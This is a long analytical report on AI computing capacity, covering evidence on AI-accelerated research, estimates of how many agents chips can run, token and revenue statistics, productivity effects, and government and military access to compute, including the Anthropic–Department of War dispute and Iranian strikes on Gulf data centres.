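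AI-driven research could explain the acceleration, but so could a return to large-scale pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing capacity that had been available all along. The data fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on log-perplexity than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, even though OpenAI's capacity had grown enormously between the two. OpenAI's models improved over those years mainly through later stages of training, which log-perplexity does not measure.

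The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also says a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests it does not think the wave has arrived. The loss data are therefore better evidence that computing capacity improves models when developers use it well than that AI already does most of the research.

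More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, though with wide uncertainty.

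The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, so it may have received the same boost from reasoning training a year later. If AI research had added a second boost, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not.

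Staff estimates can't settle the disagreement. METR (2026) cites reported productivity gains of about 2× and 4× but advises caution about both. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as many lines of code with the help of its Mythos model, but only 4 of the 18 surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the tools around it.

### What better AI researchers would do to the value of chips

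In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measured research skill in terms of computing capacity. In each of its eight tasks, a model or a human expert designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Each participant gets 40 hours on one H100. A model that reaches the best expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours has a "compute multiplier" of 2, the same gain as running every experiment on a chip twice as fast.

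Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 times the efficiency of the best of at least two experts on each task, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

These gains may be smaller in real research. The best score that models reach, regardless of how much computation they use, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rules on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant. The tasks also don't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. In 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, the models mostly combined or adjusted known methods and never produced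 an idea with a component new to the literature.

If the result held in leading companies, the American lead in experiments would be larger than the lead in chips. With ten times the capacity and AI researchers 2.3 times as efficient as human experts, American companies would have an advantage equal to 23 times the capacity, or 12 to 44 times across the margin of error. This assumes that their Chinese rivals have equally good human experts and keep them in charge. Keeping experts in charge would be the better choice if the rivals had only models like Kimi K3, which is 0.45 times as efficient as the experts, or GLM 5.3, the best Chinese model tested, which is 0.59 times as efficient.

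Chinese companies would narrow this gap when their models caught up, but if the multiplier kept doubling every three months, a three-month lag would mean a twofold difference in experimental efficiency and a seven-month lag a fivefold difference. American companies could also keep methods discovered by their internal models secret for longer than human researchers have kept theirs. China would then lose part of the benefit of shared methods and fall further behind, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

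The strongest version of this effect requires AI to replace researchers almost completely. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an economic model of self-improving AI. In the model, progress could sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers. It could not sustain itself if a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments.

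## How computing capacity becomes work done by AI

The work that AI models do is usually measured by the number of tokens they read and write. Under mid-range assumptions, one million H100e could run about 20 million AI agents at once. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from under 1 million to over 250 million. The economic effect is smaller and slower than one would expect from these numbers, because people still do the parts of most jobs that agents can't.

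### From chip time to tokens

Producing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each weight that the model uses for that token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but activates 32 billion for each token, which takes about 64 billion operations. At its full rated speed, an H100 could produce about 31,000 tokens a second.

Real chips produce far fewer tokens than their peak arithmetic speed would allow, often because of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read. One reading serves all users, but the rack must also read each user's KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in that user's session. With 1,000 users and about 8,500 tokens per session,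 the caches bring the total reading time to roughly 1.35 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes half a millisecond or less, so memory bandwidth limits the rack's speed.

The caches grow with the length of the session. At 128,000 tokens, which a long coding task can easily reach, reading the weights and 1,000 caches would take about 8 milliseconds, six times as long. Adding users doesn't reduce the cache reading per user, because each user has a separate cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes this step as limited by bandwidth "regardless of batch size".

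Operators can use the idle arithmetic units to process other users' incoming requests. Arithmetic becomes the limit again when requests are short and a rack serves more than about 870 users. Keeping the units busy is harder during long sessions, which are typical of agents.

Chips also fall short of their rated bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth, partly because moving data between chips takes time. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, with small models serving a single user, an H100 reached 27% of its peak bandwidth, while an L4, which has less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, reached 81% of its own peak.

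### How many agents a million H100e could run

A first estimate ignores memory and divides the available operations by what each agent needs:

agents = (H100e × rated speed × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters, the chips achieve 10% of their rated 8-bit speed, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second:

1,000,000 × (1,979 × 10¹²) × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 100 × 10⁹ × 50) ≈ 20 million

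None of these inputs is well known for the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* guesses that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters and that inference achieves 5% to 30% utilisation.

| Change to the example | Agents, million |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 32 billion active parameters | 62 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 6.6 |
| 30% utilisation | 59 |
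| 5% utilisation | 10 |
| 35 tokens per second | 28 |
| 230 tokens per second | 4.3 |
| All three favourable changes | 265 |
| All three unfavourable changes | 0.7 |

Session length can matter as much as any of these factors. For a model the size of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second, the formula gives 88 million agents. Epoch AI's fuller calculation covers 3.4 million Blackwell chips, or about 8.5 million H100e. Scaled down to one million H100e, it gives 67 million users with short requests, 20 million with typical coding requests, and 1.7 million with requests of 128,000 tokens. The last figure is probably too low for real agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, while an agent that keeps its cache between steps doesn't have to process the whole session again.

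The formula also doesn't account for the loss of total output when a model runs faster. Dean considers 1,000 of the inference chips expected for 2027, equal to 100,000 H100e. They could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster copies would run 30 times as quickly, but the chips would produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

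At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e and American companies at most 17.2 million. If half of each total ran agents like those in the first example, China could run 28 million agents at once and the United States up to 170 million. The American lead would probably be smaller for long sessions, because the United States leads by less in memory bandwidth than in computing power.

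### From agents to workers

To convert AI agents into an equivalent number of human workers, analysts have to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI tries two methods. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on how many tokens an AI model needs to do the same work. In METR's software tests, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day. The 20 million agents in the example would produce about 86 trillion tokens a day, which equals the work of 360 million people by the first method and 11 million to 107 million by the second.

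The second method seems better, because it measures finished tasks. It applies only to tasks that the model can do at all.

Published estimates differ widely even after adjusting for the number of chips:

| Estimate | Chips used, million H100e | Digital workers, million | Workers per million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in 2025 | 0.48 | 7 (range 0.4 to 300) | 15 million |
| The same chips, compared with the human brain | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.2 million |
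| caseymilkweed, for the world at the end of 2024 | 4 | 8 | 2 million |
| 01.me, for the world in early 2026 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 million |
| Dean, for one company in early 2027 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 million |

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, assumes that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on the personal website 01.me, assumes that eight chips support only 15 agents at 100 tokens a second each, after keeping half the capacity free for busy periods. Its throughput per chip is several times lower than in Epoch AI's Blackwell calculation. It also starts from a world stock of 6 million chips, although about 16 million H100e were probably running by the end of 2025. Dean's count is low because each copy works at around 20 times human thinking speed. Counting that speed in full would give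 about 15 million workers per million H100e.

The brain comparison divides the number of operations the chips perform per second by 10¹⁵, the number a human brain may perform per second. It is the weakest of the five comparisons because nobody knows the brain's number well and a language model need not work like a brain.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if AI reached expert-level research ability at today's running costs. Such estimates describe what the hardware could support, not how many jobs AI has taken over.

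### Tokens, users and revenue

Token volumes are large and have grown about tenfold a year by some measures, but the published figures are hard to compare.

| Tokens processed | Date | Trillion per day |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 103 |
| Google, models sold to developers | October 2026 | 46 |
| China | March 2026 | 140 |
| China | June 2026 | over 500 |
| World | First half of 2026 | about 440 |

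The first row comes from PitchBook's *Q3 2026 Machine Economy Rising* (2026). The second comes from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), which also reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users. The world figure is an estimate by the research group Exponential View, which Epoch AI cites.

*‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) puts China's daily use in March at 140 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times the level two years earlier. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts it at over 500 trillion in June. Use seems unlikely to have grown more than 3.5 times in three months, so the June figure may include more kinds of use. It is also higher than the world estimate from about the same time, so those two can't both be right if they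 use the same definition.

Chinese models also lead in one widely reported weekly ranking. In the last full week of November, they processed 166 trillion tokens and American models processed 14 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026). The data almost certainly come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, because the number of consecutive weeks Chinese models have led matches earlier reports about it. Together, these totals average only about 26 trillion tokens a day, a little over half of what Google sells to developers. The ranking also groups tokens by the country where the model was developed, which doesn't show where the chips or the users are.

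Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. In March, 01.me listed a price of $0.42 per million output tokens for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and $15 for leading American models. At those prices, the American models in the weekly ranking would have earned about three times as much as the Chinese ones from a twelfth as many tokens. This is only an illustration, because most tokens are input tokens, which are cheaper, and prices have changed since.

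The same page puts the annualised revenue of the main AI providers at about $90 billion in early 2026. The companies it names, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are all American. But this counts revenue by the seller's country, so it doesn't show how much came from customers in the United States. It also leaves out revenue that AI brings in indirectly, for example by choosing advertisements.

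### What programmers produce with AI

Programming is the best place to look for results because programmers are among the heaviest users of AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that this included about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, which is within the range that METR's tests imply AI needs to do a full day of human work. This level of use does not show that Meta doubled its output.

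*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply bad, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers who have to double a count can also split their work into smaller pieces.

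Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple model shows how a large gain can shrink in this way. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor g and leaves the rest unchanged, total output rises by this factor:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ g)

A 2.8-fold increase in coding speed and a 1.3-fold increase in releases would be consistent with coding making up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. On that assumption, doubling coding speed again would raise releases from 30% to 42% above the starting point, and infinitely fast coding would raise them to 56% above it.

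AI's share of software work could grow if it also took over reviewing and testing. Until then, a company with twice as many tokens may produce much less than twice as much software.

### Growth from building and growth from using

Building data centres raises a country's output even if they are then used poorly. Epoch AI cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of total growth. The direct boost to American production may have been smaller, because GDP excludes imports and most AI chips come from Taiwan.

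Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. The hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about $360 billion in 2026. If it stayed at that new level in 2027, its direct contribution to growth would fall to roughly zero, even though the companies would install as much equipment as in 2026. Any growth from AI would then have to come from how people used it.

That second kind of growth should appear in productivity, the output from each hour of work, but so far it is hard to find. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios reported in November that AI investment was one reason for the government's upward revision. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

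If the tens of millions of agents that American chips could run were each doing the work of one employee, output per hour would be rising much faster. AI could still have affected productivity without it showing in these figures, because other changes in the economy may have hidden the effect and national accounts miss much of the value of free services.

### Who gains when a model runs across borders

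A user in one country can send a request to a data centre in another, where a third country's model answers it. The gains then go to several places. 01.me estimates that a model provider would charge about $980 a month for one digital worker, and its assumed profit margins divide the money like this:

| Recipient | $ per month |
|---|---|
| Makers of chips and memory | 60 |
| Nvidia | 180 |
| Power and facilities | 65 |
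| Cloud company | 205 |
| Model provider | 470 |

If an American cloud company runs an American model in Malaysia, American companies receive $855 of the $980. Malaysia's share comes mostly from the $65 for power and facilities, plus any tax on the cloud company's profit.

The customer may gain more than any of them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The customer keeps the difference, at least until competitors adopt the same tools and prices fall. Workers who lose income to AI are usually in the customer's country as well. A country with no AI chips that rents computing capacity can therefore get much of the benefit and bear much of the disruption.

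American chips often run Chinese models. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, found that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, so its models spread abroad mainly on American chips. Feldgoise et al. argue that this brings revenue to Chinese developers and influence to China, which undermines Washington's aim of having the world use American models.

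Financially, the United States does fairly well from the arrangement. Nvidia and the cloud company still get their $385. American companies lose the largest payment, which is for the model, but its Chinese developer doesn't necessarily receive it either. When anyone can download the weights, competition between providers should lower prices, so that customers keep most of that money.

The loss of influence is harder to quantify. Developers who build their products around a Chinese model may stay with its successors. The American rule of November 2026 restricts computing capacity for Chinese companies, but it does not seem to stop American companies from running downloaded Chinese models. A ban on that would be hard to enforce abroad and would take customers away from American cloud companies.

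### Whether more chips mean proportionally more output

Epoch AI argues that if AI could fully substitute for human workers, a country could double its workforce by doubling its chips, and its economy could grow many times faster than it does today. This argument for a proportional effect is sound if its condition holds, but today's models can't do many of the tasks in most jobs.

Some of those tasks are physical or require someone's trust or approval. Others are digital but awkward for AI agents, such as operating ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of this work, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about as many tasks as people did. But agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and 01.me concludes that they are no faster than people. Companies that still run on old desktop programs may have to replace them before extra chips help much.

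Adoption takes time even where models work. In mid-2025, only about 47% of developers in a Stack Overflow survey used AI daily. A Chinese official said in mid-2026 that just over 30% of the country's larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). PitchBook estimates that agents handle about 1% of the $20 trillion of work that AI could affect.

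Some capacity is also idle. Xinhua reports that China had 2,185 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, and that the country's computing facilities were 71.4% utilised. The utilisation figure covers all kinds of computing, so the rate for AI chips could be higher or lower. If it were the same, using the idle chips would increase China's active AI capacity by 40%.

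Analysts disagree about whether chips or demand will limit AI. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks a lack of chips is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of human-like AI systems, which will depend more on how many people want them. In Shiller's median case, most of these systems are companions and assistants for consumers, so their number can't grow far beyond the number of people. Programmers' agents have no such limit, and they use the long sessions that chips handle worst. Epoch AI expects a shortage, because demand for tokens has been growing about 10× a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4×. Epoch AI's view fits 2026 better, since Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy hours and the price of renting chips rose.

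An extra chip in 2026 therefore probably had a paying user, at least in the United States. But chips go to the most valuable uses first, so each doubling of capacity should add less value than the last unless the models improve or companies reorganise their work around them.

AI research may be the main exception. Most of it is digital, and its results can make the next models better at everything else. Chan and colleagues think this research could accelerate sharply once AI does nearly all of it, though they list bottlenecks here too, including training runs that can take three months or more and the chips needed for experiments.

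*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if the cost of computing fell by three quarters every year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 worth in six years. The tasks that still required people would then become the bottleneck, and companies would have a much stronger reason to automate them.

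## What governments and armed forces can draw on

Companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a national total is a poor guide to what a government or army can use. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies held 40% of AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and 80% in early 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. A government that needs more capacity than it owns can buy access from companies or try to compel them to provide it.

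### Capacity that governments own

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Its 27,648 Nvidia chips had a combined performance of less than 4,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Large systems of that period were mostly used for scientific research. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with over 50 times Summit's performance.

The leading company systems grew 2.7× a year between 2019 and 2025, while the leading public systems grew 1.9× a year. If both rates continued, the gap between them would double every two years. Much of the difference comes from money. Investors put billions into AI companies, and the hardware in Colossus alone cost about $7 billion.

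The public share may be even lower than these figures, because the dataset leaves out many of Google's chips. But Pilz and colleagues relied on public information, so they would have missed any secret military system. Such a system is unlikely to be very large, because a government would struggle to hide one the size of Colossus, which needed as much power as 250,000 households.

### Buying access

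Armed forces rent computing from the same cloud companies as civilian customers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract that includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also hosts the US military's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir created. Ukraine runs its battlefield management system, Delta, on a public cloud.

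Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed that renting one GB200 costs $10 an hour. At that price, the contract's $9 billion would rent about 100,000 of these chips for a year, which is roughly 250,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the likely world total at the end of 2026. The contract probably buys much less AI capacity than this, since armed forces also need ordinary storage and software.

Agencies can also buy access to a finished model. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top secret work. In July 2025 it signed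 a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

This agreement could bring in at most $100 million a year, which was about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026 and 0.2% by the end of May. The department therefore could not put much pressure on the company just by threatening to stop buying.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

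In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

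President Trump acted an hour before the deadline and told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with the company. This threatened Anthropic much more than losing the department's business would have. The company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

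Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, justified the designation by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of military operations. Evidence in court contradicted him by showing that Anthropic supplies a copy of the model and, once the copy is in use, can't change it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

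A government therefore has a good deal of control over a model it has already installed. It still needs the developer for the next model, because Claude can't be updated like ordinary software and each new version completely replaces the old one. A government that lost access to new versions would fall behind within months at the current pace of progress.

The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice of its designation, Michael wrote to its chief executive that "we are very close here" on a contract. By mid-April the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. But Hegseth had noted that the department had many other vendors without such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A single developer has little power to impose conditions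 on the government while its competitors are willing to accept the government's terms.

The courts have disagreed about what the government may do. The law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the department had used two laws against Anthropic. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the designation under one of the laws was illegal. The judge accepted that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers.

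A federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the department obtains vital AI technology during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the government, with one judge dissenting. The court found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to.

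### Compulsion in the United States and China

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the clearest recent sign that the US government might commandeer private AI. He chose the supply chain designation instead, so the lawsuits did not test whether the Act could force a company to provide a model on the government's terms. Making a company cooperate is also harder than cutting it off, because an order to hand over an existing model might work, but the government would need the company's staff to build the next one.

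The Chinese government has told companies which chips to use. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the government told data centre operators to buy over half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials have also reportedly told AI developers to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering whether to let them have Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. These instructions put the companies at a disadvantage, because Chinese chips are slower and their software is less mature. The instructions are good evidence that the state can influence what companies buy, but weaker evidence that the army could take over a company's data centres.

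China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy much of their AI through ordinary procurement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined thousands of the PLA's public procurement documents. Many of the requests involve small sums and short deadlines, which Bresnick interprets as a way of finding out quickly and cheaply what works. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the documents. Anyone can download their weights, so the PLA needs only enough chips to run them.

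The PLA is also trying to get American chips. Bresnick found no indication that US companies supply them and thinks third-party distributors probably do.

### Which military work needs large data centres

Training a leading model takes far more capacity than most military work. A government with 10,000 H100s could supply about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is less than twice the estimated training compute for GPT-4 and about 7% of the estimate for Grok 4. Even with today's training methods, the resulting model would be well behind the best commercial models.

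Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. The same 10,000 chips could run about 200,000 agents at once, on the mid-range assumptions that gave 20 million agents for a million H100e. Even if long sessions cut this number to a tenth, 20,000 agents could do a great deal of intelligence analysis. A modest government data centre may therefore be enough for many purposes if a company supplies the model.

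More computing capacity could help cyber operations, because additional chips allow more AI agents to search different programs for weaknesses at the same time. However, a better model may matter more than a larger number of agents if a weaker model would not detect the weaknesses.

Intelligence from images and signals uses both large and small chips. Bresnick argues that armies need advanced chips to combine data from many sensors and to run systems that advise commanders. The PLA may want these systems partly to make up for inexperienced officers. But recognising objects in images doesn't necessarily require advanced chips. Some of this work has to happen in the field, where a drone may lose its connection to a data centre. The small, cheap drones that the PLA wants in large quantities need much smaller chips, because one that draws 1,000 watts would be impractical. Tighter export controls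 would probably do little to stop China from building such drones.

The PLA also wants virtual battlefields for training, and models of how its opponents might behave. Language models could play the opponents, which would take the same kind of computing capacity as running other AI agents. Physical simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, so a country's total in H100e is a poor guide to how many of those simulations it could run.

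### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The discovery is of obvious interest to intelligence agencies. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

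The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA advised an immediate move to the newer standards. American agencies may already have known about the weaknesses. If not, they learned of them from two companies that chose to report them, one of which was still fighting its designation as a security risk.

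Since the companies are keeping their methods secret, outsiders cannot judge how much computing capacity the work took. The work may have depended more on the quality of the models than on the number of chips. Either way, the government did not own the models that made the discovery.

Two companies found such weaknesses independently, so another developer with an equally capable model probably could too. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs," and have brought forward the change to their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Chinese developers' released models are three to seven months behind American ones by most measures, so a Chinese developer might be able to find the same weaknesses at about the time the two companies finish. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models may give them a longer lead, but many other organisations will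 take longer to switch.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Military use of commercial data centres also gives an enemy a reason to attack them. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, Amazon confirmed in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). RUSI describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. They disrupted banking and payments in the region.

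Evidence for the later attacks is weaker. At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. The Financial Times identified it as AWS, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). On 21 July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, but AWS' public status page did not confirm a new attack, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi was only threatened, by an Iranian general who published the threat in April with satellite images of the site, according to Small Wars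 Journal.

In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

Moving AI work would be harder because it needs spare AI chips elsewhere, and these are scarce. The attacks on Amazon's Bahrain and UAE regions are limited evidence of how well the largest AI sites would survive, because those regions opened in 2019 and 2022, before companies began building such sites.

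RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the US or Israeli armed forces used the data centres. International law allows an attack on a site that serves both civilians and the military only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker can rarely judge this for a cloud data centre, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move work from one site to another.

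Governments might protect their data by keeping copies in several countries, but American companies' sites abroad may be targets. The UAE is also considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### The loss of a large site, its power or Taiwan's factories

Losing one large site would usually hurt its developer more than its country. The 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 would be about 4% of the capacity hosted in the United States in autumn 2026. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, with about 250,000 H100e, had a seventh of the capacity the company used at the end of 2025. Huawei's Horinger site has about 2% of the capacity hosted in China, so China is less exposed to a single attack.

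An attacker could also stop a data centre without hitting the chips. The March strikes damaged Amazon's buildings and disrupted their power supply. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, so a site that lost one and had no spare might stand idle for a long time. Sites with their own gas turbines depend less on the grid but need a steady supply of fuel.

TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips at its factories in Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped those factories, existing chips would keep working for some years, but few new ones would replace or add to them. If production stopped at the start of 2027, the world's stock of AI chips would end that year at about 40% of the level expected at recent growth rates, or somewhat more counting chips already in production.

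Such a halt would affect the United States more than China, because SMIC makes chips for Huawei on the mainland. If SMIC's factories kept running and Huawei added about a million H100e in 2027, the American lead in hosted capacity would shrink from about 7:1 to about 6:1. Armed forces in both countries would have few new chips to buy, and would have to take capacity from companies and their customers if they needed much more.

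## Whether a lead in computing capacity gives a country a strategic advantage

At the end of 2025, American companies used up to six times as much AI computing capacity as Chinese ones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that such a lead matters only if it lets one country do something to the other that it couldn't do before. A cyberattack that the other side can't stop would qualify, but a higher score on a general benchmark would not.

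By that standard, the American lead in computing capacity probably matters most for cybersecurity and for the number of AI agents the country could run. The lead in models shows little sign so far of growing by itself.

### The argument that a lead compounds

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper the company published in May, argues that the United States could turn its present lead into a lasting one. The argument has four premises:

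1. A company with more computing capacity can run more experiments, so it finds better training methods sooner.
2. Better methods produce better models, which then do more of the next round of research.
3. The leading company can keep most of its discoveries from its rivals.
4. The rivals can't get enough chips to catch up in time.

If these hold, Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Egan expects a similar self-reinforcing cycle.

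Extra chips speed up research, but less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that an American company with 3.5 times the computing capacity of a Chinese rival does research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the chips would double the speed.

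If r is the ratio of the two research speeds, the Chinese company needs a year to cover ground that the American one covers in 1/r years. As long as no discoveries pass between them, the lag grows by this amount:

extra lag per year = 12 months × (1 − 1 ÷ r)

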